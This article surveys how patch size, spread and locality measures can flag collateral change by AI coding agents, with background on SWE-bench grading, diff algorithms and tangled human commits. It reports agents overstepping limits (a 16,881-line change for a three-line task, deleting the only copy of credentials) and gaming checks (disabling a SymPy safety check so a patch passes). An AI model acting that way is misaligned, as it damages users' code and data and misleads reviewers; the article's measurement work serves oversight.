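# Patch footprint and edit locality as measures of collateral change by coding agents

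## What is a patch footprint, and what is it meant to reveal?

A patch, or diff, records the difference between two versions of a program's source code as lines added and deleted in each file. Its footprint is how much of the code it touches, counted in files, directories, blocks and lines. Researchers have taken a renewed interest in these counts since AI systems began writing patches with little supervision. These systems sometimes change code that nobody asked them to change, and the most visible sign of this is a patch far larger than the task requires.

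*Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the restructuring that AI systems mix into their bug fixes, reports an extreme case from the open-source project balatro-rs. The task was to remove three lines of dead code, which serves no purpose in the program, but the system changed 16,881 lines in 89 files. Developers compared the result to a buffer overflow, a kind of security flaw. In another project, the task was to raise a timeout so that an unreliable test would stop failing, and the system again added unnecessary code. The developers replied that test code needs no defensive programming, asked for the "absolute minimum", and wanted the surplus removed before the patch went any further.

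Changing 16,881 lines for a three-line job is obviously excessive, even without a measure. It is much less clear that the same counts can detect excess in ordinary patches, where it may be ten lines or even one.

### Repositories, patches and agents

A software project keeps its code in a repository, a folder of files and the history of their changes. A version-control program, usually git, stores that history as a series of commits, each a saved version of the files that can be compared with the one before.

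Suppose a web shop has a function that checks discount codes, and the shop wrongly refuses customers who type a code in lower case. A patch for this invented bug might look like this:

```diff
--- a/shop/discounts.py
+++ b/shop/discounts.py
@@ -41,2 +41,2 @@
 def is_valid(code):
-    return code in ACTIVE_CODES
+    return code.upper() in ACTIVE_CODES
```

The top two lines name the file. The line with the at-signs gives a position in the file and starts a hunk, a run of neighbouring lines that contains changes. A minus marks a deleted line and a plus marks an added one, so an edited line counts as one deletion and one addition. The footprint of this patch is one file, one hunk, one added line and one deleted line.

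On GitHub, a site that hosts repositories, people report bugs and ask for features by filing an issue. Someone who has a patch for the issue opens a pull request, a request for the project's maintainers to merge the patch into the main code. Another developer normally reads the diff first and accepts it, asks for changes or rejects it. This code review takes longer when the patch contains surplus changes.

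A coding agent is a language model equipped to read code, plan a change over several steps, run the tests and submit the result by itself. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness, the layer of software that gives the model its instructions and tools, and repeatedly runs the model's commands and feeds back the output. Other researchers call this layer a scaffold and use "harness" for the software that runs a benchmark. The paper cites a count of more than 456,000 pull requests by five leading agents over six months, in more than 61,000 repositories. At that volume, a measure that identified the patches most in need of careful review would be useful.

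### How benchmarks grade a patch

The usual measure of coding agents would not supply that number. It derives from *SWE-bench*, a benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from old pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They kept merged requests that resolved an issue and edited test files, then split each one in two. The changes to test files became the tests for the task, and everything else became the developer patch, the human solution that many papers call the gold patch.

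SWE-bench then ran the tests twice, first without the developer's patch and then with it. A test that fails the first time and passes the second (fail-to-pass) shows that a patch has fixed the issue. A test that passes both times (pass-to-pass) checks that a patch hasn't broken behaviour that already worked. Tasks without a fail-to-pass test were dropped, which left 2,294 tasks from an initial pool of about 90,000 pull requests.

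An agent gets the text of the issue and the repository as it stood just before the human fix (the base commit). To grade the agent's patch, the benchmark software takes a fresh copy of the base commit, adds the task's tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. The task counts as resolved if every listed fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes, and an agent's resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves. Much later work uses SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human developers screened for fairness. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists other offshoots for different programming languages, issues that include images, and new features. The grading has changed less than the tasks. For example, *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) also uses fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests.

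This process gives each patch a single pass or fail. The software never compares the agent's patch with the developer's, so a patch that changes three lines and one that changes 16,881 get the same result if the same tests pass. The omission is reasonable, because Jimenez and colleagues wanted to allow solutions that differ from the human one, and a penalty for differing would have discouraged them. But it leaves the tests as the only check against unwanted changes. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request edited. They ran every test file in each repository on patches from three agents that SWE-bench had accepted, and an average of 7.8% failed.

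Even the full set of tests can miss a plain mistake. Wang and colleagues describe a patch for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Under one setting, a safety check in SymPy raised an error about imaginary coordinates for points that had none. The developers corrected the check, but the agent switched it off under that setting, so SymPy would build points with coordinates that really are imaginary. The patch is a few lines long, and it passed the benchmark. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026) warn in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* that "resolved" means only that the run passed the benchmark, not that a maintainer would accept the patch.

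### Locality, over-editing and collateral change

Footprint can be measured from the patch alone. Edit locality is how closely the edits keep to the code that the task concerns, so measuring it also requires deciding which code that is. Researchers often use the developer's patch as the reference and treat an edit as out of place if it falls outside the functions that the developer changed. This is convenient but a little unfair to an agent that found a different correct fix elsewhere.

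Over-editing is changing more code than the task requires, even if the result passes the tests. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) define it relative to a known smallest fix. In their example, changing one line fixes an off-by-one boundary error in a function. GPT-5.4 instead deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks, data type conversions and special handling for missing values. Both fixes pass the same five tests. The definition only makes sense where a smallest fix exists and is small, so Zhu and colleagues restrict it to local repairs and exclude new features and restructuring, where a broad rewrite may be what the user asked for.

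The smallest fix for a bug in a real repository is usually unknown. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) gets around this by undoing one block of changes in a finished patch at a time and checking whether the tests still pass.

A collateral change is a modification that the task did not call for and the user would not want. The second half of that definition is hard to apply, but *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) gives examples in a scoring guide for a language model that judges agents' actions in coding sessions. An agent may add a missing import, or update the calls to a function whose form the user asked to change, because the request cannot succeed otherwise. (Lim and Neo call such edits "strictly necessary collateral", so their use of "collateral" does not imply harm.) Renaming things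 beyond the fix, reformatting whole files, loosening a test and upgrading a dependency that nobody mentioned all count against the agent.

Scores under the guide also depend on facts that aren't in the code. An edit scores worse if the user had told the agent to change only one file, and better if the agent told the user about the edit. Two identical patches can therefore get different scores, which no measure computed from the patch alone could reproduce.

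### Large, unneeded and unwanted

"This patch is large", "this patch contains things it did not need" and "this patch contains things the user did not want" are separate claims, though it is easy to infer each from the one before. The web shop example can illustrate all three.

A patch can be very large and still contain only changes the owner needs and wants. Suppose the owner asks to rename the function `is_valid` to `is_active_code` everywhere, and 140 files call it. A correct patch edits all 140 files, perhaps several hundred lines, because any file that kept the old name would call a function that no longer exists.

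The agent fixes the lower-case bug and adds the line `code = code.strip()`, which removes stray spaces around the code. None of the shop's tests uses a code with a space in it, so they pass with or without the line. Goel and colleagues would therefore count the line as unneeded. That verdict depends on the oracle, their word for any check, usually a test suite, that accepts or rejects a version of the program. Without the line, the program might fail a fuller test suite, and the owner may want the line if customers paste their codes out of e-mails. For this reason, Goel and colleagues treat the share of unneeded code as an upper bound on the true excess.

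**A patch with an unwanted part.** The agent replaces the faulty line with `return bool(code)`, which accepts any code that is not blank. Lower-case codes now work, but so do codes that customers invent, which the owner would strongly object to. If no test tries an invented code, the patch passes. Its footprint is the same as that of the correct fix: one file, one hunk, one line added and one deleted. Undoing the change would not reveal the problem either, because the old line brings back the bug and the lower-case test fails again. The SymPy patch is a real example of much the same problem.

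A patch can be large without being wasteful, and it can do harm even if it is small and contains no waste. Size is still worth measuring because larger patches tend to carry a greater risk of unnecessary changes. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung et al., 2026) draws on earlier research on code review to argue that reviewers reject large patches more for this risk than for the size itself. Many of the changes that enlarge a patch are ones a reviewer would object to, such as edits to unrelated files, a whole function rewritten to change one line, a new copy of a helper the project already has, or reordered imports. But a large footprint indicates collateral change only if the extra lines are both unneeded and unwanted, and either condition may not hold.

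### An alarm that costs almost nothing

Despite this, the footprint has the advantage of being easy to measure. Git can count the changed files and lines almost instantly, for a patch of any age in any programming language. This doesn't require running the program, writing tests, or having a person or model judge what the user meant. The alternatives take much more work. Goel and colleagues had to rerun tests with single blocks removed, across a collection of more than 56,000 blocks, and Lim and Neo need a language model to read through each session.

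A patch footprint is easy to compute, but it covers only the patch, which compares the first and last states of the files that git tracks. In an example from Goel and colleagues, an agent writes a script to reproduce a bug and deletes it before finishing, so the script doesn't appear in the patch. Diffs also omit files on git's ignore list, which is where projects commonly put anything that holds passwords. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a test folder to tidy, and three deleted a file that held the only copy of a set of credentials. The diff would show that loss only if git tracked the file.

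A check based on footprint can flag a large patch that is fine, such as the shop's renaming, or miss a small patch that does damage, such as the one that accepts every discount code. Large, acceptable patches also occur in real projects. The developer patches in SWE-bench, all of which maintainers merged, average 32.8 changed lines in 1.7 files, but the largest changes 5,888 lines. Lowering the limit catches more small bad patches but also flags more good ones. No limit can separate the correct discount fix from the disastrous one, because their counts are equal.

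## How are the size and spread of a patch measured?

Nearly every measure of patch size starts from the numbers of added and deleted lines that Git reports for each file. Luo and colleagues add the two to get total changes and subtract deletions from additions to get net changes. They also count edited files. They exclude the unchanged lines that a diff shows around each edit for context, because the number shown depends on a setting. Shayanfar and colleagues use the same two counts to calculate the share of additions, which is added lines divided by total changes.

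The table gives these counts for four patches from the previous section. The renaming is assumed to edit two lines in each of the 140 files.

| Patch | Files | Added | Deleted | Total | Net | Share of additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct discount fix | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Fix that accepts any discount code | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4's rewrite for a boundary error | 1 | 60 | 5 | 65 | +55 | 0.92 |
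| Renaming a function across the shop | 140 | 280 | 280 | 560 | 0 | 0.50 |

The total is larger for GPT-5.4's rewrite than for the one-line fixes, but it is by far the largest for the harmless renaming. The net change measures how much the code grew, so it is large for the rewrite but not for the renaming. However, it would also be zero for a patch that replaced 300 lines with 300 quite different ones. Git prints dashes instead of line counts for binary files such as images, so a replaced image adds only to the number of files.

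A share of additions near 1 could mean that an agent piled new code onto a working function, or just that the user asked for a new feature. Shayanfar and colleagues call this share "Novelty", but they warn that it describes only the form of the edit, so an added comment raises it as much as a new function does. Developer patches in FeatureBench score close to 1 because the benchmark's makers deleted working code from projects and asked agents to restore it.

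Churn is an older name for the amount of code that changes, and relative churn divides it by the size of the code before the change. Sixty changed lines give a relative churn of 0.01 in a file of 6,000 lines and 0.75 in a file of 80. The ratio helps identify files that an agent has largely rewritten. But it depends on how the project divides its code into files, and a new file has no earlier size to divide by.

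The number of hunks is a rough first measure of spread. *Characterizing Multi-Hunk Patches* (Nashid, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) counts hunks by the `@@` header lines in the diff, so the result depends on how Git displays the changes. By default, Git shows three unchanged lines on each side of an edit and merges hunks when these surrounding lines touch or overlap. Two edits with four unchanged lines between them therefore share one hunk, but they form two hunks if the user asks for no surrounding lines.

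Correct fixes often have several hunks. Nashid and colleagues found that 372 of the 835 developer patches in Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs, had at least two hunks, and 244 of those 372 patches changed only one file. The hunk count doesn't measure how far apart the hunks are, so two hunks might be ten lines apart or in unrelated parts of the project.

### How widely the edits spread

Entropy measures how evenly a patch distributes its changed lines over the files it touches. For a patch $P$ that touches $n$ files, let $p_k$ be the share of all added and deleted lines that fall in file $k$. Shayanfar and colleagues compute

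$$H(P) = \frac{\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 (1/p_k)}{\log_2 n}$$

and set the result to 0 if the patch touches only one file. Suppose a patch changes 100 lines in two files, 90 in one and 10 in the other. The sum comes to 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47, and since $\log_2 2$ is 1, the entropy is also 0.47. An even split of 50 and 50 gives 1, the maximum.

Dividing by $\log_2 n$ keeps every result between 0 and 1, but ten equally edited files then score 1, just as two do. Shayanfar and colleagues therefore advise reading entropy together with the file count. Entropy is a worse guide to collateral change when a patch has 91 changed lines in the right file and one stray line in each of nine others. That patch's entropy is 0.22, less than half that of the 90/10 patch, although it touches eight more files. Entropy is also no help with most of SWE-bench, where the typical developer patch edits a single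 file.

The formula comes from information theory, where Claude Shannon used it to measure uncertainty about the next symbol in a message. *Predicting Faults Using the Complexity of Code Changes* (Hassan, 2009) applied it to the history of software projects. Hassan argued that developers lose track of a system when changes are scattered across it. For example, someone who edits a dozen files to add a feature may later forget many of the steps.

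Hassan calculated entropy for periods of a project's history rather than for single patches, using each file's share of the lines modified in a period. In one illustration, four files have shares of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which gives an entropy of 1.69 bits, or 0.84 after dividing by the maximum of 2. On six large open-source systems, a version weighted toward recent periods predicted later faults with less error than a count of earlier modifications did. According to *Co-Change Graph Entropy* (2025), defect prediction researchers still use the measure widely.

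The 2009 formula divides by the logarithm of the number of files in the whole system, or of the number modified recently, rather than the number a patch touches. In a system of 1,000 files, the whole-system version would give 0.10 for a patch that edits two files equally and 0.33 for one that edits ten equally, so they tie only in the later adaptation. Hassan also left out bug fixes, which make up most SWE-bench tasks, partly because they are likely to be more scattered than other changes.

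Entropy ignores where the files are. Radius, another indicator from Shayanfar and colleagues, is the share of the repository's directories that a patch reaches:

$$R(P) = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{f \in P} \mathrm{Anc}(f)\right|}{|D_{\mathrm{repo}}|}$$

Here $\mathrm{Anc}(f)$ is the set of directories on the path to file $f$, and $D_{\mathrm{repo}}$ is the set of all directories in the repository. In a repository with 40 directories, a patch that edits two files in `src/auth` reaches two directories, `src` and `src/auth`, so its radius is 2/40, or 0.05. A patch that edits one file in `src/auth` and one in `deploy/ci` reaches four directories, so its radius is 4/40, or 0.10.

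A single file five levels deep would score 5/40, more than the pair in unrelated places, because radius measures coverage, not distance. A file in the repository's top folder has no directories on its path, so it adds nothing to the radius. Projects often keep dependency lists and build settings there, and an agent could edit all of them without raising the radius. Git's own summary of spread prints each directory's share of the changes, but by default it leaves out any directory with less than 3%. A stray edit in a large patch could easily fall below that.

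Nashid and colleagues compare the hunks of a patch in pairs. With the weight they chose for file distance, the score for two hunks is

$$\mathrm{Div}(h_1,h_2) = \frac{D_{\mathrm{lex}} \cdot (D_{\mathrm{ast}} + 2\,D_{\mathrm{file}})}{3}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{lex}}$ is how much the edited text differs, $D_{\mathrm{ast}}$ is how far apart the hunks are in the structure of a file (1 if they are in different files), and $D_{\mathrm{file}}$ is how much of their directory paths the files don't share. Each runs from 0 to 1. The score for the whole patch is the average over all pairs, multiplied by the natural logarithm of the number of hunks.

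Suppose two hunks have a text distance of 0.9. The pair scores 0.30 if they are in two files in `src/auth`, and 0.90 if one of them is in `deploy/ci` instead. Hunks with identical text score 0 wherever they are, because the rest of the formula is multiplied by the text distance. This suits the shop's renaming, which has an entropy of 1 but would have a low divergence if the calls look alike. However, Nashid and colleagues designed the score to study which bugs are hard for language models to fix, not to detect excess changes.

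### How much other code depends on the edited code

A one-line edit can matter more in a function that the whole project uses than in one that nobody calls. Shayanfar and colleagues measure this with four indicators, which they collectively call Centrality. Each indicator is a share of some repository-wide total.

Fan-in and fan-out are based on import links, where one module (in Python, a file) imports code from another. Fan-in is the fraction of the repository's import links in which the imported module contains a function or method that the patch modifies. If there are 200 links, and the patch modifies a function in a module that 30 others import, fan-in is 30/200, or 0.15. Fan-out is the fraction in which the importing module contains a modified function or method. Neither measure includes dependencies that don't appear as imports. Edits outside functions don't count either, so adding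 a bogus code to the shop's `ACTIVE_CODES` list could leave both at 0.

The churn indicator is the share of the project's commits in the previous 180 days that touched at least one of the patch's files. If 45 of 300 commits did, the value is 0.15. (Relative churn counts lines instead.) Adding one line to a changelog that most commits update would raise the indicator, although such an edit is rarely risky.

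Mass combines a function's length with its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through its code. The indicator divides the total mass of the functions that the patch modifies by the total mass of all functions in the repository. Changing one line of a long function full of branches therefore counts as much as rewriting it.

These indicators could flag small patches in sensitive places, which line counts cannot do. But they describe where an edit is made, not what it does. The correct fix and the one that accepts every discount code modify the same function, so they have the same fan-in, fan-out, churn and mass. Shayanfar and colleagues computed these values only for developer patches, to compare the tasks in five benchmarks. Their results don't show whether high values are associated with collateral change.

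### What distorts the counts

Git computes the differences between two saved versions only when asked. Different sets of added and deleted lines can turn the old version into the new one, so the number of changed lines depends on the diff algorithm. Myers, the long-standing default, searches for a short list of edits. Histogram matches rare lines that both versions share, then compares the lines between them.

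*How Different Are Different diff Algorithms in Git?* (Nugroho, Hata and Matsumoto, 2019) describes a Java function in which a developer inserted a check before an existing line. The Myers algorithm matched up curly braces, which are common in Java code, and listed the untouched line as both deleted and added. The Histogram algorithm treated the line as unchanged.

Nugroho and colleagues compared the two algorithms on 14 Java projects and found that, depending on the project, line counts differed for 0.8% to 6.2% of changed files and 1.7% to 8.2% of commits. *Analyzing and Evaluating the Behavior of Git Diff and Merge* (Glodny, 2025) compares the output of Git's algorithms with the smallest possible line diff for 163,974 pairs of file versions from Git's own history. Each of the three standard algorithms produced a larger diff than necessary in about 1.6% of cases, and those diffs were only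 about 5% larger on average.

The choice of algorithm should therefore have little effect on an average over thousands of patches, but it can have a large effect on the result for a single patch. Glodny constructed a file in which moving one line from the top to the bottom makes Histogram mark the entire rest of the file as changed, while comparing the same two versions in the opposite order produces a diff of just two lines. Glodny also saw similar behaviour in real commits that moved blocks of code. A smaller diff isn't always better. When Nugroho and colleagues judged a sample of diffs by eye, they preferred Histogram's for 62.6% of the code files and Myers's for 16.9%.

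Whitespace can cause larger errors. Putting 50 lines inside a new `if` block indents all of them, and a plain line diff counts 50 deletions and 50 additions on top of the new condition. Hassan removed re-indentation and updates to copyright notices before computing entropy, and Nugroho and colleagues set Git to ignore whitespace and blank lines. Ignoring whitespace is risky in Python, where indentation determines which lines belong to a loop. Moving a `return` four spaces to the left can make a loop run to its end instead of stopping at the first item, and a diff that ignores whitespace would show no change.

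Moved code counts twice, once as deleted lines and once as added lines, so moving a 100-line function adds 200 to the total. Git can colour moved lines differently, but this doesn't change the count. Git can also detect renamed files, and by default it pairs a deleted file with a new one if about half or more of the content matches. If an agent renames a 400-line file and edits ten of its lines, the patch counts as 20 changed lines in one file with rename detection on, and 800 changed lines in two files with it off.

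Some files in a repository are the output of other programs. A lock file, for example, records the exact version of every package a project uses, and adding one package can change hundreds of its lines. Excluding these files gives a better idea of how much code the agent wrote, but it also hides unrequested package upgrades. Counting the files separately is safer.

Leftover scripts account for some of the most extreme published figures. Luo and colleagues manually checked successful patches from 28 systems for test edits and bug-reproduction scripts. In the four systems whose patches averaged more than eleven times the size of the developer's, 79% to 100% of successful patches contained such edits or scripts. In each of the other 24, at most 54% did. Users probably don't want these scripts, but they are easy to delete and don't show that the fix itself is bloated.

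### Lines, tokens and syntax trees

A line diff counts the correct discount fix, which only inserts `.upper()`, as the same size as a fix that replaces the whole line. A token diff splits the code into its smallest meaningful pieces, such as names, operators and brackets, and counts how many are added or deleted. The correct fix adds four tokens, while the fix that accepts any code adds three and deletes two, so the two are still close in size. Git's word diff is a rough version of a token diff. Zhu and colleagues also go beyond line counts with their excess edit distance, which compares a model's patch with the smallest fix.

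A syntax-tree diff parses both versions into trees of their grammatical structure and looks for a short list of operations that turns one tree into the other. Nugroho and colleagues mention several such tools. Some recognise moves, so moving a function can be a single operation instead of 200 changed lines, and one labels the type of each edit, such as a change to a method's declaration or body. The diff omits reformatting that doesn't change the structure, but it would still show the shifted `return` in Python.

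However, these tools need a parser for each language, and one of them handles only Python, Java, C and C++. Parsers also commonly discard comments, so an agent could fill a file with pointless comments without increasing the count. Nugroho and colleagues note that researchers still widely use line diffs because they are simple and fast.

### Dividing by the developer's patch

Even an accurate count is hard to interpret alone, because a difficult task may need a large patch. Luo and colleagues therefore divide the count for each agent patch by the count for the developer patch on the same task, average these ratios and subtract 100%. An agent scores +200% if it changes 12 lines where the developer changed 4.

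Such ratios can become very large when the developer's patch is tiny. Suppose the developer edited one line, which counts as two changes, and the agent made the same edit but left behind a 200-line script. The ratio is 202/2, or 101, an increase of 10,000%. If the developer's patch had contained 200 changes, the same script would have added only 100%. One such task can dominate an average. If the agent matches the developer exactly on nine tasks and leaves the script behind on the tenth, the mean increase is 1,000% but the median is 0%.

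Ratios of net changes are even less reliable, because net changes can be zero or negative. If the developer edits one line, as in the discount fix, the net change is 0 and the ratio is undefined. If the developer's patch shortens the code by ten lines and the agent's lengthens it by five, the ratio is −0.5. The formula turns this into −150%, which wrongly suggests that the agent added less code than the developer. Luo and colleagues don't explain how they treated such tasks. Their headline figures are medians over 28 systems, which limits the effect of a few extreme systems. But each system's own figure is a mean over tasks, so a few extreme tasks within each system can still distort the result.

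Shayanfar and colleagues take the base-10 logarithm of the ratio instead. An agent's count that is double the developer's gives +0.30 and one that is half gives −0.30, so the two cancel out. The plain ratios, 2 and 0.5, average 1.25, which would suggest an excess of 25%. They also sort the ratios into five bands: below 0.5, 0.5 to 0.8, 0.8 to 1.25, 1.25 to 2, and above 2. A patch with a ratio of 101 then counts the same as one with a ratio of 3, because both fall in the top band. This discards the size of the extreme cases but makes the estimate of how often an agent exceeds the developer's patch more dependable.

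The developer's patch may contain more than the tests require. Comments and docstrings make up 33.8% of the lines in FeatureBench's developer patches, so an agent that skips them seems to have changed less code. An agent can also match the developer's file count with different edits, for example by leaving out one necessary file and editing an unrelated one.

A new request usually has no developer patch to divide by, but a team can compare the agent's patch with earlier patches it has recorded. Shayanfar and colleagues recommend a separate baseline for each combination of model and harness, because the patch sizes associated with success differed between the combinations they tested.

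## How often do human commits mix unrelated changes?

Dividing the size of an agent's patch by the size of the developer's makes most sense if the developer changed only what the task needed, but developers often change more. Someone fixing a bug may also rename a confusing variable and correct a comment in the next function, then save everything as one commit. Researchers call a commit that mixes changes made for different purposes a tangled commit. *Atomizer* (Zhu, Tian et al., 2026) cites published estimates that 11% to 40% of commits are tangled. Much of the variation comes from differences in what researchers count as a separate purpose.

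### Counting tangled bug fixes

The term "tangled" comes from Herzig and Zeller (2013), in *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes*. They inspected more than 7,000 commits from five open-source Java projects and called a commit tangled only if they had no doubt that it mixed unrelated changes. Some were easy to identify because the commit message listed two bug reports, or a fix and some cleanup. Between 7% and 20% of bug-fix commits were tangled, depending on the project.

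These figures are lower bounds because Herzig and Zeller left 82% of the 3,047 bug-fix commits undecided. They judged 298 to be tangled and 251 to be clean. Tangled commits therefore make up 54% of those they could classify, but the share is probably lower among the rest, since a tangled commit is easier to recognise when its message mentions the extra work. Of the tangled commits, 73% combined just two tasks.

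Tangling also distorts records of where bugs occur. Researchers often count a bug against every file that its fix touched, including files that the developer edited for some other reason. Herzig and Zeller used an algorithm to split the tangled commits, then counted again. They found that the original counts were wrong for an average of 16.6% of a project's source files, with a range of 10% to 38%. These numbers are approximate because the algorithm makes mistakes. Measures of edit locality can be distorted in the same way if they treat every file in the developer's patch as relevant to the task.

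### Labelling every changed line

A commit counts as tangled whether it contains one stray line or is mostly cleanup. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2020) measures how much of each commit fixed the bug, using labels on 289,904 changed lines. The lines came from 3,498 commits that fixed 2,328 bugs in 28 Java projects of the Apache Software Foundation.

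Sixty-four volunteers labelled the commits line by line. Each had a degree in computer science or a related subject, or at least a year of Java experience. They could mark a line as part of the bug fix, a test, documentation, whitespace, a refactoring (restructuring that preserves the program's behaviour) or an unrelated improvement. Four people labelled each commit independently, and a label counted as the consensus if at least three of them chose it. Volunteers who labelled 200 commits, agreed with the consensus on at least 70% of lines and helped review the paper could become co-authors, and 45 did.

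The table shows the results for all files and for production code, which here means Java files other than tests and examples.

| Label | All changed lines | Production code |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the bug fix | 25.1% | 49.2% |
| Test | 39.6% | 0.0% |
| Documentation, including comments | 14.0% | 21.7% |
| Whitespace | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| Refactoring | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Unrelated improvement | 0.5% | 0.6% |
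| No consensus, but nobody chose "bug fix" | 6.0% | 3.1% |
| No consensus, and somebody chose "bug fix" | 8.9% | 14.3% |

Only a quarter of the changed lines fixed the bug, but most of the others were unobjectionable. Adding a test with a bug fix is good practice, and Herbold and colleagues call such mixtures benign. Even in production code, only about half of the changed lines were agreed to be part of the fix. The median share per commit is higher, at 75%, because a minority of commits with much lower shares pull the overall figure down.

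Refactorings and unrelated improvements are the more troublesome kind of tangling. Labellers agreed on at least one refactored production line in 7.8% of commits and at least one unrelated improvement in 2.9%. The disputed lines may include many more. Depending on how one counts those lines, 12% to 35% of bugs had a fix with tangling that would interfere with research on automatic program repair. This range includes the 15% that Herbold and colleagues take as Herzig and Zeller's lower bound.

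The 14.3% of production lines in the last row matter most for measuring collateral change, because at least one labeller thought the line was part of the fix and others disagreed. Random mistakes explain only some of this disagreement. Herbold and colleagues used the lines where one labeller disagreed with the other three to estimate that a labeller makes a random mistake on 9.0% of production lines. If mistakes were independent, exactly two of the four labellers would make one on $6 \times 0.09^2 \times 0.91^2$ of lines, or about 4%, which is less than a third of the observed share. Most of the disputes were about whether a line was part of the fix, a refactoring or an unrelated improvement. Even experienced programmers looking at a finished patch therefore often disagree about which lines the task required.

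Software that automatically removes refactorings can also remove lines that fix the bug. The labelling website used a tool called RefactoringMiner to suggest labels, but the human consensus was that 21.6% of the lines it marked as refactorings fixed the bug.

### Edits that follow from other edits

Some edits greatly enlarge a patch's footprint but involve little work. In *Non-Essential Changes in Version Histories*, Kawrykow and Robillard (2011) describe a commit to Azureus, a file-sharing program, that changed over 700 lines in 77 methods across 24 packages (Java's equivalent of folders). The developer had renamed a single class, and nearly all the other changes updated code that used the old name.

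Kawrykow and Robillard call an edit non-essential if it is cosmetic, generally preserves behaviour and reveals little about the code it touches. Such edits include updates that follow from a rename and changes to local variable names or to redundant uses of the keyword `this`. Their tool detects renames, restores the old names and compares the files again to find which differences disappear. They ran it on more than 24,000 commits from seven Java projects, ignoring whitespace and comments.

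Depending on the project, 2.6% to 15.5% of method updates consisted entirely of non-essential edits. The share rose with commit size, from 2.6% in commits that modified one to three methods to 14.2% in commits that modified 20 or more. These large commits made up 2.4% of the total but contained over half of all non-essential updates. A high count of edited methods is therefore an especially poor guide to how much a developer did.

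However, "non-essential" doesn't mean unneeded. As with the shop's renaming, reverting one of the updated references in Azureus would break the program.

### How an algorithm untangles a commit

Untangling a commit means sorting its edits into groups that each serve one purpose. Suppose the web shop's developer commits three edits together. The first adds `.upper()` to `is_valid` in `discounts.py`. The second, six lines below, changes the date format on receipts. The third, in `admin.py`, makes the shop store new discount codes in upper case. The first and third edits fix the lower-case bug, and the second is unrelated.

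Herzig and Zeller's algorithm starts by listing the method calls and definitions that a commit adds or deletes. It then gives every pair of these edits a score for how likely they are to belong together, based on five signals:

- **File distance:** the number of lines between two edits in the same file, divided by the file's length.
- **Package distance:** for edits in different files, how much the files' package names differ.
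- **Call graph:** how closely a chain of method calls connects the two edits.
- **Data dependency:** whether both edits read or write the same variable.
- **Co-change history:** how often earlier commits changed the two files together.

In the shop example, file distance would favour grouping the fix with the date format change. Data dependency would favour grouping it with the edit in `admin.py`, because the fix and that edit both use the list `ACTIVE_CODES`. Only the second grouping is correct, and whether the algorithm finds it depends on how it combines the signals.

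The algorithm starts with each edit in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the highest score. The score for two groups is that of their best-matching pair of edits, so one strong link can join two large groups that otherwise have little in common. Merging stops at a chosen number of groups or when no score is high enough.

The correct way to split real tangled commits isn't known, so Herzig and Zeller tested the untangling algorithm on artificial ones, which they made by combining commits they had judged to be untangled. They told the algorithm how many groups to form. On average, it placed 80% of edits correctly when they had combined two commits, 66% for three and 58% for four.

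Dias, Bacchelli and colleagues (2015), in *Untangling Fine-Grained Code Changes*, obtained other signals by recording edits as developers saved them. The best predictors that two edits belonged together were the time between them, the number of other edits in between and whether they changed the same class. Seven developers used the resulting tool for two weeks in their normal work, and its average success rate was 75%. A finished diff doesn't include the time or order of the edits, but a log of an agent's session could.

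Edits made close together in time can also be unrelated. In *ChangeBeadsThreader*, Yamashita, Hayashi and Saeki (2020) describe a developer who adds a line that logs the program's state and, moments later, corrects the arguments of a function call. An algorithm groups the two edits because they happened close together. Yamashita and colleagues argue that no algorithm can untangle changes perfectly because the idea of a "task" is ambiguous, so they built a tool that lets developers split and merge the suggested groups.

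### From dependencies to purposes

Later methods rely more on dependencies between pieces of code. Flexeme builds a graph of these dependencies, adds variable names and looks for clusters. SmartCommit builds a graph of hunks, divides it and lets the developer adjust the result. It also avoids groups that would not compile. UTango trains a neural network to represent each change together with the surrounding code, then clusters the representations.

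Dependencies can also link edits with different purposes. Zhu, Tian and colleagues give an example from shadow, a set of programs for managing user accounts. One edit changed a variable's declaration to remove a compiler warning, and another corrected a call to the wrong function. Both edits involve the same variable, so a method based on dependencies groups them together.

The Atomizer method uses a language model to infer why the developer made each change. It first collects connected edits into small pieces, along with the unchanged code needed to understand them. For each piece, the model describes what changed, how this affects the program and why the developer probably wanted it, then writes a one-line summary. The model next groups pieces with similar purposes. A second prompt tells it to review each group by looking for the main purpose and rejecting any piece that doesn't fit. The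 grouping and review steps run up to three times.

Zhu, Tian and colleagues compared Atomizer with earlier methods on artificial C# commits, each made from two or three real ones. The table gives the share of changed statements that each method assigned to the right group.

| Method | Main basis for grouping | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Herzig and Zeller | Distance, dependencies and history | 28.3% |
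| Flexeme | Dependencies and variable names | 33.0% |
| UTango | Learned representations of code | 45.4% |
| Atomizer | Inferred purpose | 57.0% |
| SmartCommit | Links between hunks | Not tested on C# |

Atomizer was also the most accurate method on Java commits, where the comparison did include SmartCommit. Inferring the purpose step by step seems to help, since accuracy on the C# commits fell from 57.0% to 49.8% when Zhu, Tian and colleagues asked the model for a summary directly. The low score for Herzig and Zeller's method can't be compared with the 80% they reported, because their tests counted only method calls and definitions.

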